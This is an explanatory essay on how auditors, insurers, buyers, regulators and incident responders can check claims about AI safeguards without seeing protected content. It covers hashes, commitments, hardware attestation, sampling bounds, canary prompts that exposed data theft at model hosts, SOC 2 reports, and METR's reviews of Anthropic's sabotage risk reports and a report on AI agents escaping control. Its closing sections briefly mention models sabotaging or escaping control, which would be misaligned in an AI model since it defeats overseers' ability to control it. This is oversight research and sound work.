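# How outsiders can verify claims about AI system controls without seeing protected content

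## Control claims, protected content and who needs to check them

Companies that run AI systems make claims about their safeguards, such as that a chatbot keeps no customer data or that the released model is the one testers examined. Auditors sign reports on these claims, insurers use them to set premiums, buyers rely on them when signing contracts, regulators accept or challenge them, and investigators start from them when something has gone wrong. Most of these people cannot inspect the evidence directly, because it contains trade secrets, personal data or details that would help an attacker. Verifying a claim therefore means finding out whether it is true without access to much of the evidence.

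*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as measuring or characterising a system. For example, checking that a filter ran is verification, while measuring how much it catches is evaluation. The paper's survey of practice up to December 2025 found that most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and that few looked at safeguards, as opposed to the models' abilities.

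A control is a safeguard or procedure that a company says it applies to an AI system. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, whether it trained the underlying model or rents it from a developer. A control claim is a statement that a named control existed, ran or worked on a stated system in a stated period. Nobody could check a statement like "We take privacy seriously", because it doesn't specify a control, system or period. Protected content is whatever the operator is not allowed or not willing to disclose. The verifier is whoever or whatever checks the evidence, and the relying party is whoever makes a decision based on the claim.

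Suppose an operator runs an AI agent that answers customers' questions by chat. The operator claims that every message the agent sent in September passed through version 4.2 of a personal-data filter, a program that looks for things like home addresses and card numbers, and that the system blocked every message the filter flagged. The messages, the filter's rules and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) are protected. The claim doesn't cover how well the filter recognises personal data, so it could still be true if the filter missed a foreign tax number.

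### What stays closed, and why

Weights are valuable because they are expensive to make and easy to copy. RAND, an American research organisation, traces them to large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief would get the benefit of those investments without making them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them. As a measure of what such methods are worth, it reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. An operator that rents its model may have no right to show the weights to anyone, and may not have a copy of them.

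Prompts and user data effectively belong to the customers. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) describes how AI systems retrieve private records to answer questions. A medical assistant, for example, might retrieve a patient's file. South notes that readers can often still infer details as intimate as drug use from redacted data, so blacking out the names does not make such text safe to share. This rules out the most obvious way to satisfy an auditor, which is to send a redacted copy of users' chats.

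The operator keeps its safeguard rules secret because anyone who knows what a filter detects can word a request to evade it. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold details of how they think people might misuse their models to make weapons. The state law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

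With private test questions, it is often the verifier who keeps content from the operator. Harack (2026) gives two reasons in *AI Verification*. An operator that sees the questions beforehand can "teach to the test", and some questions are themselves dangerous, such as those that probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Only the first reason applies to an auditor who plans to send the filter 500 invented messages containing fake card numbers, but it is enough to justify keeping the messages secret.

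Legal privilege can also protect incident files. A company's lawyers often direct the investigation after something goes wrong, and in many legal systems their communications with the company are shielded from compulsory disclosure. Showing the file to an outsider can forfeit that protection, even against people suing the company, so an operator may refuse to show it to an outsider it trusts.

These reasons are not equally negotiable. An operator can choose to reveal its own trade secret if the contract is worth it, but it cannot waive its customers' privacy on their behalf.

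### Five parties, one claim

The auditor must decide whether to sign a report stating that the claim is true, and strangers may rely on that report. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, warns that when a client plans to publish a report, some of its readers are unknown when the work begins and may not understand its purpose. An auditor who wrongly signs can be sued and loses the reputation that clients pay for. Auditors also face pressure to sign quickly. The Journal of Accountancy reports accountants' warnings that a push for high-volume reports on service companies' controls may reduce quality and objectivity.

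For this operator, the regulator is most likely a data-protection authority, which must decide whether to investigate or use its staff on another case. If it closes the case because of a false assurance, the people whose data leaked get no remedy, and other operators learn that they can make untrue claims without being penalised. Some laws prohibit the false statement itself. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, bars large developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, except where the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

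An insurer decides whether to cover the operator, what premium to charge and what to exclude. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly characterised. An insurer that wrongly believes the claim charges too little for the risk it covers. If many of its policyholders use the same filter and that filter fails, the insurer may have to pay for all of them at once.

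A procurement team is deciding whether to buy or renew the agent, and on what terms. If the supplier's claim is false, the agent exposes the data of the company's own customers. The company is answerable to them, and a refund from the supplier won't undo the harm. Brundage and colleagues add that the standard of reasonable care for deploying advanced AI is unsettled, so a court may later find the purchase negligent. They also say that false claims harm honest suppliers, who pay for real safeguards while less careful competitors spend less and make similar claims.

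The incident responder arrives after a customer complains that a stranger's address appeared in a chat on 14 September. Within hours, the responder must decide where to look first and whether to switch the agent off. A responder who accepts the claim without checking it will rule out the filter and search elsewhere while the leak continues. The operator may also face a legal deadline. SB 53 does not cover a leaked address, but its deadlines give an idea of the pace. Developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

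All five may need different information to assess the same claim. Suppose an operator claims that a filter checked every message its agent sent in September. The agent sent two million, and 400 of them skipped the filter during a nine-minute outage on the 14th. The claim is therefore false, although coverage, the share of messages that the filter checked, was 99.98 per cent. That figure is fairly useful to the auditor, who has to judge whether 400 exceptions are serious enough to change the conclusion. The insurer is more interested in how often such outages happen and what a leak would cost. A regulator will ask whose data was in the 400 messages and whether the operator knew about the outage when it made the claim. The procurement team wants to know what will prevent another outage during its contract. The responder needs to know whether one particular message was among the 400, which the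 coverage figure can't show.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Much of what outsiders can check without opening the protected material rests on three cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. It turns "Hello" into a string that begins 185f8db3, with no visible relation to the first. A film or a set of model weights would also give 64 characters. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists the two properties that make this useful: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. If the operator publishes the hash of filter 4.2 in August, an auditor who receives the file in October can hash it again and check whether it is the same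 file. A match does not show that the operator was running that file in September.

A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If the operator signs the line "Filter 4.2 was active on 14 September" and someone later changes 4.2 to 4.1, the check fails. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides proof of origin, proof that the data is intact, and protection against the signer later denying the signature. It does not hide the content, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* makes clear, so a signed log of customer messages is as readable as an unsigned one. An operator can also sign a false statement, although the signature makes it hard to deny having made that statement.

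A commitment fixes a secret in advance without revealing it. Harack describes it as a technique that lets people identify data securely without seeing any of it. Suppose the filter flagged 37 messages on 1 September and the operator wants to fix that figure now but disclose it only to an auditor in October. Publishing the hash of "37" would be a mistake, because anyone could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. So the operator picks a long random number r, computes

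c = hash(r, 37)

and publishes c. Outsiders cannot guess their way to the 37 without r. In October the operator gives the auditor both r and 37, and the auditor recomputes c. The operator cannot switch to 12 at that point, since it would need a second input with the same hash. The commitment does nothing to stop the operator from writing down the wrong number on 1 September. Its protection begins at the moment of publication.

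### Two meanings of attestation

Accountants and computer engineers use the word "attestation" differently. In accounting, according to the Journal of Accountancy, it means that an independent practitioner provides assurance on a subject that is somebody else's responsibility. American professional standards call the responsible party's statement an assertion, which O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms* defines as a declaration about whether the subject matter meets the criteria. The operator's September claim is an assertion of this kind once somebody has set criteria for it, and an auditor's report on it would be the attestation.

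Hardware attestation is a statement signed by a chip. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes a device with a unique built-in key pair, certified by the manufacturer. The device signs statements about its condition, such as which software it has loaded, and a verifier checks them against a policy.

An auditor can judge whether the operator's staff follow their procedures, which no chip can do, while a chip can report at any hour on a machine that no auditor will visit. Each also depends on the other. A customer learns very little from a program's hash alone, and Trusted Computing Group accepts that the hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit of the code. A chip might correctly report that it loaded the program with the right hash for filter 4.2, but someone would still have to read filter 4.2 to know that it looks for personal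 data.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the source of the usual names for the roles in hardware attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, announced it in January 2023. It is formally an informational document that records a consensus on concepts and terms, though people often call it a standard.

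The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, such as the known hash of filter 4.2, and applies a policy that defines what is acceptable. It may also use endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign. The verifier then issues an attestation result. The relying party applies its own policy to decide what to do, so a buyer can accept a result that a regulator finds too weak. Birkholz and colleagues similarly distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the system, from trust, a choice someone else makes about it.

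The evidence can take two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows only the result to any relying party. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. If the evidence contains personal data, the background-check model may expose that data to every relying party. An operator with protected content will usually prefer the passport model, because only one verifier sees the material while many outsiders see the result. The drawback is that those outsiders must all accept a verifier whom the operator may have chosen and paid.

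The same roles apply to human examiners. They closely match the three parties that ICAEW describes in an assurance engagement under the international standard ISAE 3000.

| RFC 9334 | Assurance engagement | The September claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Responsible party | The operator, or the server that runs the filter |
| Verifier | Practitioner | An audit firm, or software that checks a chip's signature |
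| Relying party | User | The insurer or the procurement team |

A regulator with its own inspectors is both verifier and relying party, and so is an incident responder who reads the logs and then acts on them. RFC 9334 allows one body to hold several roles, including an attester that is its own verifier. For a company, that would mean "grading its own homework", which Brundage and colleagues object to.

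The comparison between devices and human audits is weakest in how the evidence is produced. Birkholz and colleagues want the part of a device that takes measurements to work so that the part being measured cannot misreport its condition. Human audits often lack that separation. When one of the operator's engineers exports the September log for the auditor, the operator is measuring itself, and the auditor needs some other reason to believe that the export is complete.

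The operator also has to trust whoever receives its evidence. RFC 9334 lets an attester require the verifier to prove its own condition before the attester sends any sensitive evidence. Between people, a confidentiality agreement provides part of that assurance. ICAEW expects the practitioner to demonstrate independence whether the operator or the users hire them. Hardware raises a similar problem, since evidence from a chip is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely where the chip's vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, and that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

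## What makes a control claim checkable

The case for verifying a control without disclosing the evidence rests on three premises:

1. A relying party needs to know that a statement is true, and does not need to see the content behind it.
2. The operator can word the statement without revealing that content.
3. Some method can establish the statement with less trust than the operator's bare word requires.

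Where all three hold, an outsider can check the claim and the operator can keep its secrets. Each premise fails for some claims.

### Objections to the three premises

An insurer that asks whether the filter checked every message in September wants a yes, a no or a percentage, and would gain little from reading two million chats. Seeing the content may not even answer the question. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, describes helping the AI company SpaceXAI publish its recommendation engine. Releasing the weights alone could have invited fraud and would not have shown which system the company had released.

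Verification without access to protected content works less well when the relying party has to judge whether a control is good enough. A regulator who knew only how often filter 4.2 ran could not tell whether it missed foreign tax numbers. An auditor can send invented messages and count the misses without reading the filter's rules, but will find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. A regulator deciding whether the operator took reasonable care also needs to know what the operator knew and chose to do, which test results don't show. For such judgements, somebody has to read the protected material and report a conclusion.

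The statement itself can also reveal protected information. If the operator announces that the filter blocks any sixteen-digit number, people will write their card numbers out in words. Totals can reveal information too. If a buyer asks how many messages the filter flagged in September, and then asks for the same total without one customer, the difference is that customer's figure. The operator can give coarser answers, such as "at least 99.9 per cent" instead of "1,999,600 out of 2,000,000", which may be enough for an insurer but not for an incident responder.

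The objection to the third premise is that verification only moves trust to someone else. Readers of an auditor's report have to trust the auditor, and anyone relying on a chip's signature has to trust the manufacturer. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes how protected hardware can correctly identify the program it is running while that program returns the right answer and copies the customer's prompt to an unprotected machine. The customer therefore has to trust whoever read and approved the program instead of relying on the operator's word.

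A checkable claim still requires some trust, but less than relying on the operator's word alone would. One way to measure the difference is to ask who would have to lie or make a mistake for a false claim to pass. When outsiders have only the operator's word, one employee is enough. Suppose instead that an auditor compares the operator's log with a count of delivered messages from the separate company that runs the chat platform. A false claim would then pass only if the log and the count were wrong by the same number. If the operator owns the platform, the comparison adds very little.

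### Five claims about one filter

"The filter works" can mean at least five things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Filter 4.2 in September |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The program file, matched to a hash from August | True |
| It is well designed | A reading of the rules, or tests with invented messages | Doubtful if customers have foreign tax numbers |
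| It ran | Dated records of its decisions | True |
| It ran on everything | A decision for each message on a complete list | False, because 400 messages skipped it |
| It achieved its purpose | Evidence about what customers received | Unknown, with one complaint against it |

Operators tend to have good evidence for the easier claims, and readers tend to infer the harder ones from it. For example, a log of 1,999,600 filter decisions is excellent evidence that the filter ran, but it doesn't show that every message was filtered, because the log would be the same if another 400 messages had bypassed the filter.

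Proof that the filter ran on every message also establishes that the filter exists and ran, but it doesn't settle claims about the filter's design or whether it achieves its purpose. The filter could check all two million messages and still let one tax number through, or miss 400 messages without causing harm because none contained personal data. The operator's claim that the system blocked every flagged message needs a separate check that none of those messages appear among the ones customers received.

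With AI systems, it is particularly easy to mistake the existence of a control for good design. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails, and is instructed not to disclose confidential donor information. The charity could honestly list that instruction as a control. But the instruction is only text that influences what the model does, and it doesn't make disclosure impossible. Removing the agent's access to the records would be a much stronger control.

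The same essay describes a hypothetical 10,000 tests in which the agent leaks nothing, and distinguishes four possible conclusions: the testers saw no failure, the model passed the test suite, the system will not leak in use, and the system cannot leak. The tests directly establish that the testers saw no failure, but no number of tests could establish that the system cannot leak. That would require evidence about what the system can reach.

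### Binding, coverage and expiry

Suppose an auditor tests filter 4.2 on a spare server in August and finds it excellent, but the operator's claim is about the program that filtered messages between the agent and its customers in September. Binding is the evidence that connects the tested program to the one in use. It has to show that the live servers loaded the file the auditor tested, that those servers handled this agent's messages, and that nobody swapped the file during September. If any of this evidence is missing, the auditor may have tested a program that never handled a customer's message.

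*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a dishonest provider that lets an auditor certify one model and then puts another into production. Users cannot tell that this has happened. An honest mistake would look the same from outside. For example, an engineer might go back to filter version 4.1 after a fault and forget to tell anyone.

Tang complains that developers of the most advanced models may publish safety results and even invite outside auditors, but no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one in use or that the record of the tests is complete. The product name doesn't help, since "Model 4.5" might be a different model tomorrow than it is today. Tang contrasts this with proprietary operating systems, whose makers normally give every component a hash, so that two copies with the same list of hashes have the same content.

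Tang proposes three steps:

- The developer publishes a hash as part of the name of every version it deploys, and runs the model in a mode that always gives the same output for the same input, so that others can repeat a test and compare.
- It records the whole safety test inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects running code and data from the machine's owner.
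- It places a copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be released on terms fixed in advance, for example once public models are already more capable on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the hash and the test record in retrospect.

A published hash alone would do little to hold a developer to one model, because a server can display one hash and run a different model. Repeating a test requires the weights, which outsiders will not have until the escrow opens. Until then, they depend on the hardware's record of the test or on the cryptographic proofs that Tang suggests as a refinement. They still need evidence that the same model is answering customers. The escrow probably serves mainly as a deterrent, since a developer that substitutes a model knows that people will be able to compare the two later.

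The denominator of a coverage figure is easy to get wrong. The filter checked 99.98 per cent of the messages the agent sent, but 100 per cent of those that reached it. An operator could quote the second figure without lying. A checkable claim states who counted the events and which ones count, including whether the total covers messages the agent resent after an error or email summaries of chats.

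OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' AI models. According to its documentation, customers can require that their requests go only to providers with a policy of not retaining data. This requirement applies to the routing of requests to models, but not to plugins and tools that the customer switches on, such as web search. A customer who thinks the setting covers everything they send is mistaken about its scope.

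A claim about September becomes less useful for decisions about later months, even though its truth doesn't change. A procurement team that signs a contract in November, for example, cares about the following year. An expiry date, such as 90 days after the end of the period, guards against slow drift, but sudden changes usually matter more. If the operator installs filter 4.3 on 6 October, the September evidence concerns a program no longer in use, however recent it is. A new model, or a new route by which messages reach customers, has much the same effect. A claim should therefore name the events that end its validity as well as an expiry date.

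### What a clean sample can support

Checking two million messages by hand is impractical, so an auditor may check some of them. Suppose the auditor picks n messages at random and finds that the filter checked every one. If the true share of unchecked messages is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

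(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 299 randomly sampled messages contain no failures, they support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is under 1 per cent. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 299 clean messages would be 0.99^299, or 0.0495, just under 5 per cent. With 298 messages, the chance is just over 5 per cent, so the sample is slightly too small. Statisticians approximate this calculation with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean samples to estimate the upper limit on the failure rate.

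"Under 1 per cent" is a weak claim here, because 1 per cent of two million messages is 20,000, fifty times the 400 that actually skipped the filter. At the true failure rate of 0.02 per cent, an auditor who samples 299 messages has about a 94 per cent chance of finding no failures. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to sample about 15,000. Even a clean sample of that size would support only "under 0.02 per cent", but the operator claimed that the filter checked every message. A computer can easily check that claim by comparing all the filter's decisions with a full list of the messages sent, if such a list exists.

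The arithmetic also depends on the auditor choosing at random. If the operator picks the 299 messages, it can avoid 14 September, and the sample will miss the outage however bad it was. An honest engineer who exports the most recent thousand messages on 30 September will miss it too. To help prevent deliberate selection, the operator can commit to the entire list by publishing a hash of it before the auditor draws the random numbers. If the auditor announced the numbers first, the operator could alter those entries before handing over the list.

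Random selection is no help if the list is incomplete. Suppose the filter itself writes the log. The 400 messages never reached the filter, so the log has 1,999,600 entries and every one shows a check. An auditor could inspect the whole log and find no failures. The gap appears only when the auditor compares the log with a count from elsewhere, such as the chat platform's bill for two million messages. (Proving that a log is complete takes methods of its own.)

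The bound also depends on the auditor recognising every failure in the sample. If the auditor misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

### Why "nothing was kept" is the hardest claim

A claim that an operator doesn't keep messages is harder to check than a claim that it runs a filter, because a filter can leave a record when it runs, whereas not keeping a message creates no event to record. One surviving copy is enough to disprove the claim that no messages are kept, but confirming it would require searching every place a copy might be, including backups, crash reports, security tools and suppliers' machines. Sampling doesn't solve this, because nobody has a complete list of hidden copies to sample from. A log detailed enough to trace what happened to every message would itself be a record the operator keeps.

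Zero data retention (ZDR) is the industry's name for not storing customers' prompts and an AI model's answers, but companies define it more narrowly than the name suggests. OpenRouter defines it as "no routine storage after processing", which does not rule out non-routine storage. According to OpenAI's documentation, ZDR keeps customers' content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs, but some features may still store data even with ZDR on. OpenAI also retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them, according to *Our commitment to zero data retention*.

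There are good reasons for an exception like the last one, but "nothing was kept" is literally false wherever such an exception applies. Providers also disagree about how much they need to keep to catch misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), in August 2026 Anthropic was requiring business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' data retention, while OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect misuse without retaining the data.

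An operator can make a claim of absence easier to check by turning parts of it into positive statements. "The program that handles prompts has no permission to write to disk" and "this server can connect only to these four addresses" both describe settings that an examiner can inspect. Kang's group went further and proved mathematically that a small inference program cannot create files. But each of these statements covers only a particular program or machine, and a prompt usually passes through several on its way to a model.

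### What the planted secrets caught

An outsider who can't search a provider's machines can plant a canary in a prompt and wait to see whether it turns up. A canary is bait, such as a password or web link that exists nowhere else, so anyone who uses it must have got it from that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that planting canaries in two million prompts for Dragos, an industrial security company, revealed three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings that providers had ignored.

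KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method in detail. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt had its own links and fake secrets, which included working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The accounts recorded every attempt to use them, so Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting. Dragos also mapped the routes its prompts took by including in each request the address of an image on a Dragos server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. Several hundred of the roughly two thousand routes passed through at least one system that Dragos couldn't identify.

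The breaches involved three companies that host AI models. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short windows in late October, along with about 200 AWS keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three hosts knew about the theft until Dragos told them. The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

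At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. That alone doesn't prove that the hosts broke their promise not to store prompts, because an intruder can copy a request as it arrives, before the host decides whether to store it. Dragos infers that this happened in the largest breach, since some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, but the cause is unconfirmed. A host could keep its promise and still fail to keep prompts private if an attacker is already inside its systems.

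*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, fetched the links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. A fetch shows that a system read the link and acted on it, but if it comes within seconds, the system may have opened the link without storing anything. Dragos also recorded large American providers fetching links.

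One link provides stronger evidence. According to KBY Technologies, someone posted it in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people opened it within two minutes on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the full link must have come from a stored copy. KBY Technologies concludes that this was a copy of the whole prompt, but a log of links alone would explain the posting equally well.

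The AI company MiniMax published an explanation on 24 November, after OpenRouter had reported problems with its providers. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. OpenRouter had identified some of these requests as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax has since deleted the recorded links and disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed. If this account is right, a search of ordinary chat logs would miss the links because they were kept in security logs.

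Canaries avoid two of the problems with sampling because the tester writes the prompts. The provider doesn't choose the sample, and the tester has a complete list of it. Canaries also require no access to anyone's protected content. But a canary reveals retention only when somebody uses it, so a provider could store every prompt for years without being detected this way if nobody opened a link or tried a password. Kang cites a case of retention that became public another way, when the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a ZDR contract.

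OpenRouter had to act on this mixture of evidence. On 22 November 2026, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (the access points through which providers offer particular models), and notified all customers who might be affected. It did not name the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter included some endpoints purely as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. The testing showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

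Providers must now supply "appropriate assurances and validation" before OpenRouter restores an endpoint's eligibility. OpenRouter is also checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding and adapting the canary method for continual testing. The use of a canary will be good grounds for excluding an endpoint, but a test in which no canary is used will be much weaker grounds for restoring one. Suppose a provider stores every prompt, and one stored prompt in a thousand ever leads somebody to use the canary inside it. A tester who sends 299 canaries would then have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing none of them used.

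## Auditors who see the protected material and report on it

An operator can show the protected material to one trusted examiner, who agrees to keep it secret and publishes only a conclusion. This method is older than testing a provider from outside with a canary, which tells the tester very little if nobody acts on it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information on controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers, security testers and product-testing laboratories.

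Readers of an auditor's conclusion mostly can't check the work behind it, but they can look at the terms the auditor worked under, which vary a great deal.

### SOC 2 reports

Business customers often encounter this method as a SOC 2 report, which an independent accounting firm writes after examining a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The company also describes its own system and lists the controls it believes meet the criteria. Two companies with quite different controls can therefore both have clean reports, so a procurement team that cares about filter 4.2 has to find out whether the operator listed it.

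A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 1 report dated 1 September could be correct about the filter and still not cover the outage of the 14th, when 400 messages skipped the filter. The period of a Type 2 report for the second half of the year would include the outage, although the auditor might still miss it.

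Suppose the auditor draws 25 of September's two million messages at random and finds that the filter checked them all. By the formula for clean samples, that supports only the claim that less than about 11 per cent of the messages went unchecked. The chance that the sample includes any of the 400 unchecked messages is about half of one per cent. Auditors often test an automated control just once, reasoning that a program does the same thing every time, and then check that nobody changed it without approval. That reasoning works for the filter's rules, but not for the nine minutes when the filter didn't run.

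The reader of a Type 2 report sees the auditor's opinion, the operator's description and assertion, and a list of the tests with their results, including any exceptions. The reader doesn't see the messages, the logs or the auditor's working papers, and so often can't tell, for example, whether the auditor drew the sample from a complete list. Operators usually share the report only under a confidentiality agreement. The public version, called SOC 3, omits the tests and results.

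SOC 2 also lets the operator exclude its subcontractors. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what a subcontractor does and which controls the operator assumes it has, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. The alternative, the inclusive method, includes them in the examination but requires the subcontractor's cooperation. If the chat agent uses a model on another company's servers, a carve-out report on the operator could show no problems even if the host stores every prompt. A buyer who cares about data retention also needs a report on the host.

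Most reports are also out of date by the time a buyer reads them. Operators cover the months since the audit period ended with a bridge letter, which states that nothing important has changed. The operator's management signs this letter, not the auditor, so the buyer has to rely on the operator's word for those months.

All of this depends on somebody having done the examination. In 2026 Delve, a company that sells compliance services, faced allegations of fabricated compliance reports. The allegations don't establish that any particular report was false. A buyer can guard against a fabricated report with little effort by checking that the accounting firm named on it is licensed and asking that firm whether it issued the report.

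### Four levels of assurance

A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the operator chose to list. Brundage and colleagues designed a scheme for auditing developers of the most advanced models, in which the auditor must also consider what the company left out. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What could still get past the auditor | Status in January 2026 |
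|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and reports mainly on one system | Omissions and false statements | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | A determined effort to deceive | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Possibly a very sophisticated deception | Not yet feasible |
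| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Only minor falsehoods | Not yet feasible |

For the September claim, an AAL-1 auditor might test the filter and read a log that the operator exported. These checks would catch a filter that misses card numbers, but not a log that leaves out 400 messages. An AAL-2 auditor could query the servers directly, interview the engineers on duty on the 14th and compare the log with the chat platform's count. At AAL-4, the auditor would need evidence that the operator could not have faked even if its whole staff had cooperated. Interviews can't provide that, so the higher levels depend on technical tools that are still immature.

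A company that runs one customer-service agent is unlikely to commission an audit on this scale. It will probably offer its SOC 2 report and whatever the model's developer has published.

An audit finding, like a control claim, should lapse when something it depends on changes, and Brundage and colleagues want this to happen automatically. They would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with automated monitoring of settings that change often.

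### METR's work with Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. It has examined Anthropic's evidence under several sets of terms since 2025. In most of this work, METR assessed whether a model was dangerous, not whether a named control ran, but it faced the same problem of publishing a conclusion based on evidence readers couldn't see.

The first case was a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal team's draft critique, samples of test data, and answers to a checklist of facts that METR expected the argument to depend on. METR also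 interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, using four criteria:

- what kind of material the redactions covered, and how much of it
- whether the stated reasons for them were sound
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency
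- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were small, each marked in the text, and justified on balance. But Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR recommended summarising that evidence. The final version stated that Anthropic had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its review listed six significant issues in an earlier draft and three in the final version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some in the meantime.

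Under these terms, a reader who sees a redacted line has some reason to believe that it hides nothing alarming, but that reason is only as strong as the evidence Anthropic chose to supply. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers in good faith, and a developer that wanted to game the review could probably have done so. The review is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 in Brundage and colleagues' scheme.

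Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic's report was mostly clear about its evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

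The February report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, none of which readers could inspect. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. A report with no redactions may be less open than one with several, because a company that leaves evidence out of a report has no need to redact it.

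METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the approach to four companies at once (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). It assessed the risk from AI agents that escape control inside the companies that build them. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one. According to METR's account of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

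A company could also withdraw from the exercise without the public finding out, which made it easier to recruit companies for a first attempt. But readers can't know whether any companies besides the four named ones started, and a company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave.

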